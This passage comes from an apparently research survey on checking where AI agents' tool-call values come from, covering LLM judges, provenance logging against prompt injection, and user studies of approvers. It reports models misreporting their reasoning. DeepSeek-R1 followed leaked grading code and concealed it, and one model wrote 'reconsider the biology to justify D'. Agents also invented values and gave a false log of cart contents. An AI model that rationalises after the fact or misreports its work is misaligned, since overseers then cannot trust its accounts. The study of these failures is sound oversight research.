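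The five open-weight models partly discounted untrusted statements. They made errors in 6.7% of cases without the added statement, 9.5% with a contradictory statement labelled untrusted and 12.2% with one labelled trusted. These rates combine tool and argument errors and come from a stress test, so they don't show how often such errors happen in use. The label was only a line of text, and a model may respond differently to a real search result or a stored memory.

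Removing one source at a time can miss an influence entirely when two sources give the same value. Suppose the user's message and a saved trip plan both name Porto as the drop-off city, and the model writes "Porto" with the following probabilities, which are also invented.

| Text the model reads | Probability of "Porto" |
|---|---|
| Message and trip plan | 0.98 |
| Message only | 0.97 |
| Trip plan only | 0.97 |
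| Neither | 0.30 |

Removing either source lowers the probability by only 0.01, which makes both look irrelevant. Removing both lowers it by 0.68. Liao and colleagues deal with this by testing every combination of sources and calculating interactions. For two sources, the interaction is the score with both, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither:

0.98 − 0.97 − 0.97 + 0.30 = −0.66

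The large negative number means that each source can stand in for the other. Liao and colleagues use a score based on log-odds instead of plain probabilities, but the calculation is the same. With eight pieces of text, the calculation takes 2⁸ = 256 prompts, too many for routine use on a long conversation.

A source can also have no visible effect on a call until another source is removed. In one of their tasks, the user authorises two bags, while an outdated preference is for four. Qwen3-4B wrote two when it had both texts. It wrote four when they removed the user's authorisation, and two again when they also removed the old preference. The old preference could therefore decide the value in a later conversation where the user doesn't mention the number of bags.

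### Ways a derivation can misstate a value's origin

These experiments show that some kinds of unfaithful derivation occur and suggest that others are likely. Most of the direct evidence comes from models answering questions. The studies of tool-call arguments measured what influenced the call but didn't compare those influences with the model's written explanation.

| Failure | Example in the car rental | Answers to questions | Tool-call arguments |
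|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted cause | The line cites the lowest rate but not the "our pick" label | Shown | Influence shown, explanations not checked |
| Source found after the value was chosen | The agent settles on "full" and then looks for words in the message to justify it | Shown | Likely |
| One of several sources named | The line cites the message but not the trip plan | Likely | Likely |
| Position or habit presented as a reason | The agent takes the first automatic and writes that it is the cheapest | Shown | Likely |

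The cause that a reasoning trace omits may lie outside the conversation, in the system message. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, changed only the general instructions in the system message of six models. Depending on the model, this changed the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 to 57 percentage points. A derivation that cites only the user's words would omit this influence. Asking the model afterwards may not reveal it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning that changed their outputs, and the models often failed to mention those thoughts when asked to explain.

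The thirty-model replication contains a clear example of a model justifying an answer after choosing it. DeepSeek-R1 had to decide what a hospital should do about a competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. Leaked grading code pointed to seeking a legal guardian. The model returned to the code several times in its reasoning but concluded there that the hospital should respect her refusal. In its visible response, it then recommended a guardian, citing her age and isolation without mentioning the code. A reader who saw only that response would have had no sign that the answer came from the code. Dhoot quotes a more explicit example from Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

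A trace that names only one of a value's several sources is often harmless, because that source may support the value. But the omission causes trouble when someone tries to correct the value. If the user changes the drop-off city in a new message but the trip plan still lists Porto, the agent may book Porto again, and the approver won't know to look at the plan.

The evidence that position matters is weaker for recent models than for those Turpin and colleagues tested. When Young moved a wrong option to first place in each question without adding any text, the change drew only 186 of 5,976 answers to that option. But an agent may rely more on position when it picks from a long list of search results, because forty cars are much harder to compare than four exam options.

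## Tests of automatic checkers and of recorded data origins

An approver reviewing one booking can't run the car search sixty times to find out what led the agent to K-204. It is quicker to have a second model judge each value, or to have software log where the values came from while the agent works, and neither check relies on the agent's own account. In tests, both caught many wrong values, but a second model could be misled by the same kind of evidence that might mislead a person.

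### Correct values that judges reject

Ma and colleagues tested seven judges on one argument at a time. Each judge received the shortened history, the argument's description and a proposed value, then scored from 0 to 1 how likely the value was to be correct. Five judges were general language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The other two, CLM and Jev, return only a probability. Besides FC-RewardBench and FinTrace, the tests used ComplexFuncBench, a set of multi-step tasks with long tool results. The wrong calls for ComplexFuncBench came from runs of 30 models.

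The judges used the scale very differently. On ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3-8B accepted 80% of the correct values only if the cut-off was as low as 0.002, while CLM accepted the same share at 0.631. Ma and colleagues therefore gave each judge its own threshold *τ*, set so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. They then measured what they call the derivation gap for each derivation path *p*:

Gap_*τ*(*p*) = *A*_*τ*(visible) − *A*_*τ*(*p*)

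Here *A*_*τ*(*p*) is the share of correct values on that path that the judge accepts. On FC-RewardBench, for example, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 86.57% of the correct visible values and 50.54% of the correct defaults, a gap of 36.03 percentage points. The table gives the gap for the main path on each benchmark, in percentage points.

| Judge | Defaults, FC-RewardBench | History-only values, ComplexFuncBench | No-source values, FinTrace |
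|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.9 | 66.6 | 28.3 |
| Jev | 20.3 | 59.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 76.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 74.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.0 | 57.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5 | 80.5 | 32.5 |

The gaps for history-only values arose because the judges never saw the text that contained those values. The gap for defaults is more surprising, because FC-RewardBench requests have no earlier calls to cut and the default is in the description that the judge reads. Defaults in this set are also correct about as often as visible values, so the judges had no statistical reason to distrust them. On FinTrace, some distrust was reasonable, since fewer than half of the no-source values were correct. Qwen3.8-27B had a wider gap for defaults than the two smaller Qwen models.

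A judge with this bias also tends to flag the wrong argument. Ma and colleagues looked at correct ComplexFuncBench calls that contained both visible values and values from other paths. Judges gave the lowest score to a value from another path in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on the judge, compared with 49% by chance. In the car rental, such a judge might warn about the vehicle ID or the currency as strongly as about the insurance. After checking a few of these false alarms, an approver could easily start to ignore the real warning.

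### A wrong value in plain view

To find out what the judges relied on, Ma and colleagues took 257 requests from FC-RewardBench and moved one value in each from the user's message into the result of an added earlier call. That result listed eight entries, only one of which had the correct value, and the rewritten request identified that entry by an attribute no other entry had. The judges were given only the first 1,000 characters of the result. The correct entry came second in the list in one version and last, after that cutoff, in the other. The same wrong entry was visible in both versions.

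Ma and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each judge ranked correct values above wrong ones, with guessing scoring 50 per cent. The four judges in this test scored between 91.9 and 99.9 per cent when the right entry was visible, but between 39.8 and 49.0 when it was not. When the correct value was compared only with the wrong value that was visible, scores fell to between 26.7 and 39.9, so the judges usually preferred the wrong value. The judges could have done better even without the missing text, because the visible entry lacked the attribute that the request asked for.

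With the full history to read, three of the judges recovered to scores between 98.4 and 99.9. Missing text therefore explains the failure on this test, but not the trouble with defaults, where the judges already had the text. Adding a line that restated the default and listed related words from the request changed the acceptance rate for correct defaults by at most 6.2 points.

Explaining why the default applied had a much larger effect. Across all 185 correct defaults, acceptance rose from 51–66% to 73–86%, depending on the judge. In one case, a user asked for details of someone's internships without naming an organisation, so the correct value was the default, "Not specified". All four judges scored this value below their thresholds at first, but at or above them once the input explained that the default applied because the request named no organisation.

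### Evidence that fits any value

The judges evidently benefit from a derivation, but they are poor at telling a good one from a bad one. The most relevant test for derivations that an agent writes itself used 59 wrong values from ComplexFuncBench, all of which appeared in the part of the history that the judges didn't see. Ma and colleagues searched the full history for each value and gave the judge up to three snippets, each containing the value and the 150 characters on either side of it. Every snippet was genuine, even though the value was wrong.

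The snippets raised each of the four judges' average scores by 14 to 39 points out of 100. With a cut-off of 0.5, CLM, Jev and Qwen3-8B then accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two. In the car rental example, an equivalent wrong value would be drop_off_city="Lisbon", shown with the accurate but irrelevant quotation "collect in Lisbon".

In another test, Ma and colleagues changed the stated value inside an otherwise sound derivation. In one example, a user had asked for an alarm at "5 in the afternoon", and the derivation quoted those words and correctly gave 17:00. After they changed 17:00 to 15:00, all four judges rejected 17:00 and accepted 15:00, although the derivation still quoted the user's words. Such a complete reversal was rare, occurring for 14 of 749 arguments, but the overall effect was still large. On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench,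 the swaps lowered the acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points and raised that of wrong values by 20 to 58 points. On FinTrace, whose wrong values come from a mechanical rule and are easier to recognise, the acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points.

### Deriving the value before seeing the proposal

Ma and colleagues propose DEREF, short for "derived reference", a method in which a separate model, the deriver, works out the value first. The deriver reads the full history and the schema but not the value the agent proposed. For each argument it writes, in at most three sentences, what the value should be and where it comes from, or that the context doesn't determine it. The judge then reads this text along with its usual shortened input and scores the agent's value.

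On the version of the relocation test with the right entry out of view, DEREF raised the judges' AUROC to between 98.4 and 99.6. That is no better than giving them the full history, but DEREF did better than the full history on ordinary ComplexFuncBench arguments. There, Qwen3.8-27B scored 85.5 with the full history, 90.3 when it could also reason before judging, and 95.1 when it read a derivation and judged without further reasoning. The deriver was also Qwen3.8-27B, so the gain can't come from a stronger model. Models seem to do better when they work out an answer before seeing another one.

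DEREF improved AUROC by 1.4 to 22.1 points across all three benchmarks and four judges. It helped less with values that match nothing in the conversation. On FinTrace, it did not narrow the gap for these values with three of the four judges.

In a variant of DEREF, the deriver could see the agent's proposed value. The effect on average AUROC was mixed, with a rise of 2.7 points on ComplexFuncBench but falls of 2.6 on FC-RewardBench and 0.8 on FinTrace. The deriver that saw the value also endorsed wrong values more often, naming them as the expected value for 6.6% of the wrong ComplexFuncBench arguments, compared with 1.1% when the value was hidden. Qwen3.8-27B, acting as judge, accepted 18.4% of the wrong values when the deriver had seen them and 8.6% when it hadn't. In a sample of ten cases where the deriver endorsed a wrong value, eight were near misses, such as a date one day off.

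These results suggest that derivations on approval screens could mislead approvers, though this is an inference, since Ma and colleagues tested models, not people. An agent's derivation is usually closer to its proposed value than either deriver's text. The same model writes both, and whatever led it to a wrong value is likely to lead it to text that agrees with that value. If approvers respond as most of the judges did, a derivation that fits a wrong value will make them more likely to accept that value. People may do better, because they often know what they wanted, and even among the judges, the largest model mostly resisted the snippets. The snippets came without an explanation, so a written derivation may be more convincing than they were.

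An application could instead show the agent's value beside a derivation from a model that hasn't seen that value. For the insurance, such a model might write that nothing in the conversation settles the choice, and the approver would know to ask the user. Agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the same text can mislead both. On FC-RewardBench, whose wrong calls came from real models, the deriving model independently reached the same wrong value for 8.2% of the wrong arguments.

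### Logging where values come from

A provenance record avoids some of these problems because ordinary software keeps it while the agent runs. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, PACT, in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*. They designed it to stop prompt injection, but its log would also be useful to an approver.

PACT labels each value with its sources and a level of trust. The levels, from most to least trusted, are constants from the trusted software, the user's words, output from internal tools, and outside material such as web pages. PACT also gives every argument a role. For example, an email's recipient is a "target" and must come from the user or a trusted constant, while the body is "content" and may draw on a web page. Before each call, PACT checks each value's label against the requirements of its argument's role.

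When the agent combines values, the result keeps all their sources and takes the lowest of their trust levels:

merge(⟨*O*₁, *τ*₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, *τ*₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂)⟩

*O* is the set of sources, and *τ* now stands for the trust level. If the agent worked out a return date from the user's message and a depot's opening hours, the label would list both sources and have the trust level of the opening hours. Later steps can't remove a source from the label. In a controlled test, PACT stopped 100% of attacks with this memory across steps and 80% without it.

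The difficulty is to work out the sources in the first place, because the language model writes the value and doesn't attach a label. PACT uses a procedure called a resolver, which tries these steps in order:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user wrote or a trusted constant, the resolver gives it that label.
2. If the value exactly matches a field or an ID in an earlier tool result, it takes the label of that field.
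3. If the value is a known transformation of an earlier value, such as a date in another format, it takes the merged label of the sources involved.
4. If the origin is still unclear and the argument has a sensitive role, such as a payment destination, the resolver assigns a low level of trust.
5. For anything else, it asks a language model to classify the origin, and assigns a cautious label if the model isn't confident.

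The first three steps need no judgment from a model at the time of the call, and anyone can repeat them and get the same result. The fifth step does use a model's judgment, but from a different model than the one that wrote the value.

With correct labels supplied by hand, PACT made no errors on 17 test scenarios. When it had to infer everything on 20 real tools, it assigned the right role in 87.1% of cases and the right origin in 77.4%. If the 77.4% rate applied independently to each of the booking's six arguments, all six origins would be right in about 21% of bookings. The true figure could be higher because errors probably cluster on difficult arguments, but an approver still couldn't assume that every origin in such a log was correct.

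Fan and colleagues also tested PACT with five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks that includes 27 planted attacks. Their table of results shows that PACT stopped every attack, although their text gives 96.3% for two of the models. The improvement was small, since 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks failed even without a defence. PACT also prevented agents from finishing some ordinary tasks. With the three models they call strongest, agents completed 38% to 46% of these tasks under PACT, compared with 46% to 60% without it. They completed only 29% to 31% under CaMeL, an earlier defence that also stopped every attack.

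### Values that should have a source and values that need none

Some arguments have no earlier source. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls an argument derivable if its value should follow from the context, such as an email's recipient, and generative if the agent is supposed to compose it, such as the email's text. The paper's tool, ProvenanceGuard, looks for evidence only for derivable arguments. The evidence doesn't have to contain the value. For example, evidence that the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month supports a payment of $1,700.

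ProvenanceGuard makes up to three checks before a call that would change something outside the agent. A language model first checks whether the tool suits the current step of the agent's plan. It then decides which arguments are derivable and looks for evidence for each one. Last, it checks whether the context allows more than one reasonable action, without seeing the action the agent proposed. If any check fails, ProvenanceGuard stops the call.

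She and colleagues compared this with asking a model directly whether a proposed action fits the user's request. They ran both methods with 11 language models on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. The runs from Agent-SafetyBench mostly involve requests that leave something out, and those from WorkBench contain a wider mix of errors.

| Recorded runs | Direct question (%) | ProvenanceGuard (%) |
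|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| Bad runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Good runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2 | 13.0 |

The first row is the most encouraging for an argument like the insurance, where the request leaves the choice open. The increase in the number of good runs stopped wasn't statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard missed more bad runs than the direct question did, so the benefit may be smaller with strong models. The runs lacked the agents' plans, which ProvenanceGuard needs, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 reconstruct them. Mistakes in the reconstructed plans could have affected the results.

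In the second check, the model sees the proposed value while it looks for evidence, which is the weakness the snippet test exposed. Ma and colleagues adapted this check and gave the evidence it found to their own judges. DEREF did better in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. With Qwen3-8B on ComplexFuncBench, the evidence lowered AUROC from 66.8 to 64.8. Their comparison tested only one part of ProvenanceGuard, without the final check that hides the proposal.

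Evidence can also support a value but come from a source that has no business deciding it. Suppose a customer's comment in the search result claimed that full cover is compulsory on one-way rentals. The comment would support insurance="full", but only the rental company's own terms could settle the matter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, built a tool called AuthorityFlow around this distinction. Before it looks at any proposed value, AuthorityFlow fixes which sources may determine which facts in the user's task. It then lists the facts *f* that a value depends on and finds the evidence *E* for each. It accepts a fact only if

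*V*(*f*) = *S*(*E*, *f*) ∧ Auth(*E*, *f*)

is true, where *S* means that the evidence supports the fact and Auth means that its source may determine it. The call goes ahead only if every fact behind every important argument passes.

AuthorityFlow's developers tested it on 144 pairs of tasks, where one task in each pair included outside text meant to change an argument. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, AuthorityFlow reduced the share of successful attacks from 93.1% to 9.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 90.3% to 82.6%. Removing only the check on sources raised the attack success rate to 62.5%, and removing only the check on support raised it to 28.5%.

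A language model makes these decisions too, and the choice of model had a large effect. When Llama-3.3-70B did the checking instead of Qwen3.6-27B, 24.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks. AuthorityFlow's evidence record is therefore partly made up of a second model's claims, although it looks like a log.

### The booking in a provenance record

The car rental example shows how much of a tool call a program can trace by itself. The table assumes a resolver like PACT's that can search within the user's message, convert dates and read the schema's defaults.

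| Argument | What the software can match | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| drop_off_city = "Porto" | The same word in the user's message | Whether the user meant it as the drop-off city |
| vehicle_id = "K-204" | An ID field in the search result | Whether this is the right car |
| currency = "EUR" | The schema's default | Whether the default suits the user |
| pick_up_date = "2026-03-13" | "13 March", after a change of format | Whether the year is right |
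| return_date = "2026-03-16" | Nothing, unless it has a rule for "the Monday after" | How to read the phrase, if there is no rule |
| insurance = "full" | Nothing in the conversation | Whether anything settles the choice |

For four of the six arguments, the approver can find a matching source in the record without asking a model. For the vehicle ID, software could also check the derivation. The search result lists each car's gearbox and daily rate in fixed fields, so a few lines of code could confirm that no other automatic has a lower rate, and the approver wouldn't need to read forty entries.

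The recorded origins would help most with the insurance argument, where the agent's derivation contains a plausible sentence about a worry-free trip but the record has an empty entry. But this depends on how the developer sets up the resolver. If the resolver treats every word in the schema as a trusted constant, it will match "full" to the list of allowed options and give an invented value the highest level of trust.

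ProvenanceGuard's result would depend on how its model classifies the insurance argument. If the model classifies it as derivable, it should find no evidence and stop the call. If the model classifies it as generative, meaning that the agent is free to choose the cover, this check doesn't apply. The final check might still catch it, because a model that hasn't seen "full" could find that "none" and "basic" fit the request equally well. The currency, by contrast, is a correct schema default, but it would have no support under a literal reading of She and colleagues' definition of evidence, which covers only the user's message and earlier tool results.

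Generative arguments can also contain facts that need a source. Suppose book_car had an argument for a note to the depot, and the agent wrote "We land at noon, please have the car ready," though the user had never mentioned a flight or a time. ProvenanceGuard wouldn't check the note's origin, because the agent is supposed to compose it. An approver would have to read such text closely to catch the invented details, because neither the resolver's matching rules nor ProvenanceGuard's search for evidence would flag them.

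### Why a matching text may not be the cause

Like the rules that assign derivation paths, a resolver only compares the finished value with earlier text, so it can match text that did not influence the model's choice. Suppose the search result says "most customers return to Lisbon", which leads the agent to write drop_off_city="Lisbon". The resolver checks the user's words first, finds "collect in Lisbon" and labels the value as coming from the user. Both the value and its recorded origin are wrong, and the label makes the value look more trustworthy than if it had been traced to the search result.

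The vehicle ID has a different problem, because its recorded origin is correct but incomplete. The entry would be the same whether the agent compared prices, took the first automatic car or followed the "our pick" label.

Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support in their survey of agent records. A tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action but support nothing. If a record shows only that content could have flowed from a source to a claim, they call the connection a "candidate" link, a possible contribution that hasn't been established as support.

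Software can record how a value reached a call, without inferring it, if the software moves the value itself. For example, the agent could name the row it wants from the search result, and the application could copy the ID from that row into the booking and record that step. The record would not show why the agent chose that row, and finding out would take repeated runs with changed inputs.

A record could avoid false claims about causes by listing everything the model had read as a possible influence on every value. Fan and colleagues' formal guarantee assumes cautious labels, and this would be the most cautious label possible. But all six arguments in the booking would then have the same entry, the whole conversation and the schema, so the approver couldn't tell from it that the insurance needs a closer look than the drop-off city.

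## User studies of people checking agents' reasoning

However a system explains a call, the approver still has to read the explanation and notice any errors. Several research groups have measured how well people do this, mostly by showing them an agent's work after the agent had finished. People missed many errors, and one improved display made them more confident when they missed an error.

### Three studies of a web agent

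*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who knew about agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web for a user. It displays a trace of its work, with the plan, a description of each action, screenshots and summaries.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed (50%, 95% interval 19–81%), but none of the three reached the correct answer. As with insurance="full" in the car rental, the agent supplied a value because it had found none.

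Another participant ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, all three items were in the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two of them. Many participants found the trace too long and repetitive, and some opened it only if the final answer looked odd. One decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

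The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text explained the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting. The researchers wrote all three by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a tick could be wrong. Participants judged finished answers, two wrong and one right for each display.

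| Display | Wrong answers caught | 95% interval | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 22–59% | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 33–71% | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 45–81% | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 s |

The counts follow from the published percentages. The intervals use Wilson's method and treat all judgements as independent. Each person judged two wrong answers per display, so the intervals are probably too narrow, yet they still overlap widely. Each display also had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find regardless of the display.

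In the third study, the researchers compared the standard interface with a new one that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the standard interface and 77.1% with the new one. Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The study therefore doesn't show whether the new interface made people more accurate.

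The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, or 54% (35–72%). The small gain came entirely from the right answers, because participants rejected two of them with the standard trace and none with the new interface. They caught errors faster with the new interface, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271, but the interval for this difference also includes zero (*g* = −0.65, from −1.54 to 0.12).

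The clearest change was in confidence. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the standard trace and 4.82 with the new interface (*g* = 0.85, from 0.01 to 1.88). When they accepted a right answer, it was 5.05 with the standard trace and 4.71 with the new interface. So participants felt less sure about the errors they accepted with the standard trace, which could have prompted them to check again, but with the new interface they felt about equally sure whether the answer was right or wrong.

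Participants in this study could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. That may have hidden a difference between the interfaces, because someone who has already worked out the answer needs either interface less.

### Why a reasonable process convinced people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. For instance, the agent had visited a sensible website or taken the steps they would have taken.

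Such a comparison can reveal a missing step. One participant rejected an answer because the task required the agent to check whether the author of a review had a child, and it never did. But a good run and a bad run can consist of the same steps. A flowchart for the aquarium task might show the agent opening the price page, collecting the prices and adding them up. That flowchart would look the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

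Visible evidence misled people in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because there was a screenshot or a passage of text for every criterion they could think of. They checked that evidence existed but didn't always check that it settled the question, and some didn't open all the screenshots. In the third study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Most of the automatic judges that Ma and colleagues tested were also misled by genuine but irrelevant snippets.

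In the car rental, an approver who checks only that each argument has a sensible reason will accept the insurance line in the same way. A list of assumptions could expose the guess by stating that the user named no level of cover and the agent chose "full". Participants praised these lists, and two used them to find errors, but the researchers had written the lists by hand. A model that has just justified full cover by citing the user's wish for a worry-free trip may not list that choice as an assumption.

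### A recorded trace that helped

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, report a much better result with VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a diagram. The 12 experienced users of coding agents they had interviewed distrusted the agents' own summaries and preferred records of observable actions, so VibeTrace builds its diagram from the actions the software records. It shows failed actions in red and lets the user click on any action for details.

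Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with VibeTrace and five with the agent's ordinary text log. The questions covered what had happened in a run, where an error was, or what had caused it. Participants answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace (95% interval about 90–100%) and 76% with the log (about 68–84%). They took 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 with the log.

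The result suggests that people can use a trace well when they know what to look for and the display leads them to it. An approver has a harder task, because nobody has told them there is an error or asked a question that points to it. The software can also detect many of the errors in such a diagram, but a booking with the wrong insurance would run normally and nothing would be marked in red.

In one of the same paper's case studies, a user asked an agent to build a web application that suggests meals. The agent chose a visual style and colours without asking, and the user noticed only after it had delivered the finished application. He then used the diagram to go back to the point before the design work and have the agent ask him about the style first. The diagram helped him correct the choice, but he found the error by looking at the result, which someone approving a tool call doesn't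 yet have.

### Telling which step influenced which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier made the related argument that readers can't judge faithfulness from an explanation.

The study used reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple mathematics problems. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, the researchers deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence counted as an influence. Each question asked participants which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one, and exactly one had. As a hint, participants saw the version of the later sentence that the model wrote without the influencing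 sentence.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. On average they got 29.0% right (95% interval about 27–31%), while guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or familiarity with reasoning models. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

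The test is harder than it may sound, partly for reasons that matter less to an approver. In one problem, James runs 60 metres per sprint, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Many readers would choose an earlier sentence in the reasoning that restated the problem, including the 60 metres. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the restatement changed nothing, presumably because the model could still get the number from the problem itself. But the model may have used the restatement when it was there, just as either the message or the trip plan could supply "Porto" without the other.

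The low score shows that people couldn't predict what would happen if someone changed the reasoning, not that they misunderstood 71% of what they read. Levy and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find mistakes in the reasoning, so their result isn't direct evidence about whether people can check a value against its source.

### When explanations reduced overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers first studied it well before today's agents, in systems that recommend an answer and explain the recommendation.

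Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task, and the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, participants were right 88% of the time with an explanation of the AI's choice and 89% without one.

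These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. The logic questions are especially relevant because one of the researchers had written a short argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants could read a competent argument for a false conclusion, much as an approver might read a plausible derivation of a wrong value.

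On the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task for themselves and learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried showing participants the case for a second answer whenever the AI had low confidence in its recommendation. This made participants less inclined to follow those recommendations but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, since those who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves.

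*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the recommendation instead. For example, if a wrong booking costs the approver €60 and one booking in 20 is wrong, a check that catches every error saves €3 per booking on average. A busy approver may decide that €3 isn't worth reading through forty car listings.

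Five studies with 731 people in total tested the idea. An AI recommended one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it explained its recommendation by showing the path. When the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the path reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones.
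- Written directions, such as "left, up, right", led to more overreliance than the highlighted path and were no better than no explanation at all. The reader had to trace each word on the maze.
- When the path changed colour after going through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI into an error.
- In a study with 114 people, overreliance was lower when each correct answer earned a bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01.

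Explanations thus reduced overreliance when the task was hard, checking the explanation was much easier than doing the task, and a wrong explanation contained an obvious fault. This agrees with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can verify them. In the car rental example, a list of the automatic cars with their rates would work like the highlighted path, while a derivation that the approver has to check against the long search result is closer to the written directions.

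The error in the insurance line is harder to see than a path crossing a wall, because a false sentence about what the user wants looks like a true one. A developer could mark every argument for which the software finds no source, as the colour change marked the faulty part of the path.

Later studies with language models suggest that the problem persists. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which used GPT-5, the better display made people more confident in wrong answers. They also cite *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which letting people edit an agent's plan before it ran did not lead to appropriate trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a programming study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

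### What the detection rates would mean for 1,000 calls

The second study's rates give a rough idea of what is at stake. Let *N* be the number of calls, *w* the share that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong calls that the approver catches, and *f* the share of correct calls that the approver refuses. Then:

wrong calls approved = *N* · *w* · (1 − *d*)

correct calls refused = *N* · (1 − *w*) · *f*

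Suppose 5% of 1,000 calls are wrong. About 30 of those 50 wrong calls get through at the flowchart's detection rate of 39%, and 17 get through at the 65% rate for requirements and assumptions. The table also shows refusals, with ranges calculated from the 95% interval for each rate.

| Display | Wrong calls approved, of 50 | Correct calls refused, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 30 (20–39) | 79 (14–336) |
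| Citations | 24 (15–34) | 158 (45–426) |
| Requirements and assumptions | 17 (9–28) | 0 (0–230) |

The refusals matter because there are 19 correct calls for every wrong one. Compared with the flowchart, citations stop about 6.5 more errors but cause about 79 more wrong refusals, so they are worth using only if approving an error does more harm than refusing about 12 correct calls. That may be true of an irreversible payment, but a wrongly named calendar entry might do less harm than a dozen interruptions. The refusal figures are very uncertain because each display had only 12 correct answers in the study, and even an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of 24%.

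At the speeds in the study, reviewing 1,000 calls would take about 90 hours with the flowchart and 137 hours with requirements and assumptions. That is an extra 3.6 hours for each additional error caught. Thinking aloud slowed participants down, but people are still unlikely to spend several minutes on every call an agent proposes.

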